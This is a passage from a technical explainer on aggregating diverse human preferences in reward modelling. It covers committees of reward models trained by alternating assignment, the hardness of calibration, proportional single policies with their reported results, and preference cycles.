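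Exact calibration is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when all the shares are known, because some combinations of shares can't come from any set of rankings. For example, it's impossible for 90 per cent of annotators to prefer a to b, 90 per cent to prefer b to c and 90 per cent to prefer c to a. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of these preferences, so the three shares can add up to at most 200 per cent. With many responses, it becomes hard to tell which combinations are possible. A fast test for this would also give a fast way to solve minimum feedback arc set, the NP-hard problem of ordering a graph's points so that as few edges as possible point backwards. This is because the number of backward edges is a linear function of the pairwise shares, and the possible combinations of shares form a convex set. By a known theorem, a fast membership test for a convex set like this one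 gives a fast way to minimise linear functions over it.

In the experiments described earlier, ensembles of two to four reward models often beat any single model. The best single model always sides with the majority, so when 70 per cent of annotators prefer one response, its squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. The reward models in each ensemble also differed in how they ranked 100 new responses to the same prompt, so they had learned different preferences.

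A perfectly calibrated ensemble can still include a target that nobody wants. Haghtalab and colleagues constructed two populations with identical pairwise shares, so an ensemble of the first population's two rankings, weighted 60 to 40, is also perfectly calibrated for the second. Every user in the second population ranks model f fourth out of six, yet a developer using this ensemble would give 40 per cent of the weight to a target that ranks f first.

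### Training k reward models in turns

If developers know who made each choice, they can train k reward models so that each annotator has at least one that suits them. Let Aᵢ(r) be the share of annotator i's choices that reward model r predicts correctly. The aim is to find reward models r₁, …, rₖ that

maximise Σᵢ max(Aᵢ(r₁), …, Aᵢ(rₖ))

This is CC in its original form, with scores instead of approvals. The candidates are now all the reward models the network could represent. If Aᵢ(r) is instead 1 when r matches at least 70 per cent of annotator i's choices and 0 otherwise, the sum is the approval version of the CC score.

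The natural method alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that predicts their choices best.
2. Retrain each reward model on the annotators assigned to it.

The first step can't lower the total, and neither can the second if the developer keeps the old model whenever retraining makes it worse for its group. There are only finitely many ways to assign annotators, so the improvements eventually stop. But they may stop at a poor solution, as happens with k-means, which works the same way.

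Suppose each annotator wants a certain level of caution and a certain length, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Four equally large groups want (2, 4), (2, 6), (8, 4) and (8, 6). Each annotator is assigned to one of two reward models, and their dissatisfaction is the squared distance to that model. Training places each model at the average of what its assigned annotators want. If the first assignment divides people by length, the models end up at (5, 4) and (5, 6), and everyone's dissatisfaction is 9. Switching to the other model would raise it to 13, so nobody switches and retraining changes nothing. Dividing people by caution would have put the models at (2, 5) and (8, 5) and reduced everyone's dissatisfaction to 1.

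Developers can run the process from several starting points and keep the best result. One starting point can be the winners of an exact CC election over a pool of existing reward models, scored in the same way. Since neither step of the process lowers the total, the trained models will then serve annotators at least as well as the best committee in the pool. This is probably the best use of an exact solver when targets must be learned, although it doesn't guarantee the best result among all possible reward models.

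Assignments are unreliable when each annotator has made only a few choices. Suppose one reward model matches an annotator's choices 80 per cent of the time in the long run and another matches them 60 per cent of the time. With 19 choices per annotator, the median in PRISM, the method would assign about 9 per cent of such annotators to the wrong model, assuming the two models' errors are independent.

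Even the best solution may not be proportional, because the objective is a form of CC. Kraiczy and colleagues give a k-means example with six people and three targets. Four people have identical views, and the other two each have their own. The best solution gives each view one target, so the group of four gets only one, although as two-thirds of the people they are entitled to two.

### Could a single policy be enough?

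A policy can give different answers to the same prompt, so a developer might not need a committee. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train one policy to give each response with a probability roughly equal to the share of people whose favourite it is. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal these shares exactly, but they set an upper limit on each one. Anyone whose favourite is y prefers y in every comparison, so the share of people whose favourite is y can't exceed the share who prefer y in the comparison where it does worst. The policy gives each response with a probability proportional to this limit.

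In the example with nine annotators, six want a short answer, two a long one and one a referral. Suppose the first eight all rank the referral last, and the ninth prefers the long answer to the short one. In their worst comparisons, the short answer has six supporters, the long one three and the referral one. The policy therefore gives these answers 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, although 67, 22 and 11 per cent of the annotators want them.

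This approach avoids most of the difficulties of an election. It needs no approval threshold, number of seats or annotator identities, and the computation is trivial for a short list of responses. It also limits manipulation, because a group with a share w of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences.

The main drawback is that users often get an answer meant for someone else. With the probabilities above, an average of 4.3 of the nine annotators get their favourite answer on each request, compared with six if the model always gives the short answer. The experiments show the same tradeoff. The win rate is how often people prefer the policy's answer over a random film or, for language models, over the original model's answer. The last column shows how well the worst-served group does, and a score of 1 means that its favourite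 appears at least in proportion to the group's size.

| Task | Method | Win rate | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending one of 20 films | proportional | 60% | 0.49 |
| | standard reward model | 78% | 0 |
| Choosing colours, simulated people | proportional | 62% | 0.09 |
| | standard training (DPO) | 86% | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise in answers | proportional | 76% | 0.14 |
| | standard training (DPO) | 77% | 0.13 |
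| Style of answers | proportional | 84% | 0.50 |
| | standard training (DPO) | 85% | 0.38 |

The proportional policy helped the worst-served group in every task, but only slightly for expertise. In two of the four tasks, that group's favourite still appeared less than 15 per cent as often as its size would justify. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee a value above 2/m for m possible responses. This limit is 0.1 for 20 responses and approaches zero as the number of responses grows.

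Near-duplicates are another problem when the list is open-ended. Suppose the nine annotators can also choose among ten paraphrases of the short answer, and prefer each paraphrase to any other half the time. Each paraphrase then has an upper limit of 50 per cent, and together they make up 92 per cent of the policy instead of 60. Under CC, extra paraphrases would change nothing. A developer who wants a proportional policy would first have to sort responses into types, as the researchers did for expertise and style.

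*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why a better reward model may not remove the need for both committees and random answers. "Representation" here means the embedding from which a reward model scores a response, and preferences are rationalisable if assigning a single number to each response can explain them. A coarse embedding loses information by treating different responses as identical. A finer one distinguishes them, but can expose cycles in the pooled preferences that no single reward can fit.

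Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses in the orders 1 2 3, 2 3 1 and 3 1 2. Two thirds of annotators then prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. To predict these shares, the reward would have to fall by log 2 at each step around the cycle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. A single reward model therefore fits best when it scores all three responses equally. Three reward models, one per group, would fit every group perfectly. The single proportional policy also handles this case, because it gives each response a third of the time, matching the groups' sizes.

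A single reward model is still attractive if such cycles are rare or involve distinctions that people hardly care about. In experiments with ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, Dong and colleagues found that the total error was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate detail, so developers can reduce the problem by adjusting the embedding. They can't rely on training to find the right level of detail, because updating the embedding and the reward together may not reduce either source of error. If the cycles come from groups with different values, developers can separate the groups only if they recorded who made each choice, because pooled comparisons don't show who belongs to which group.
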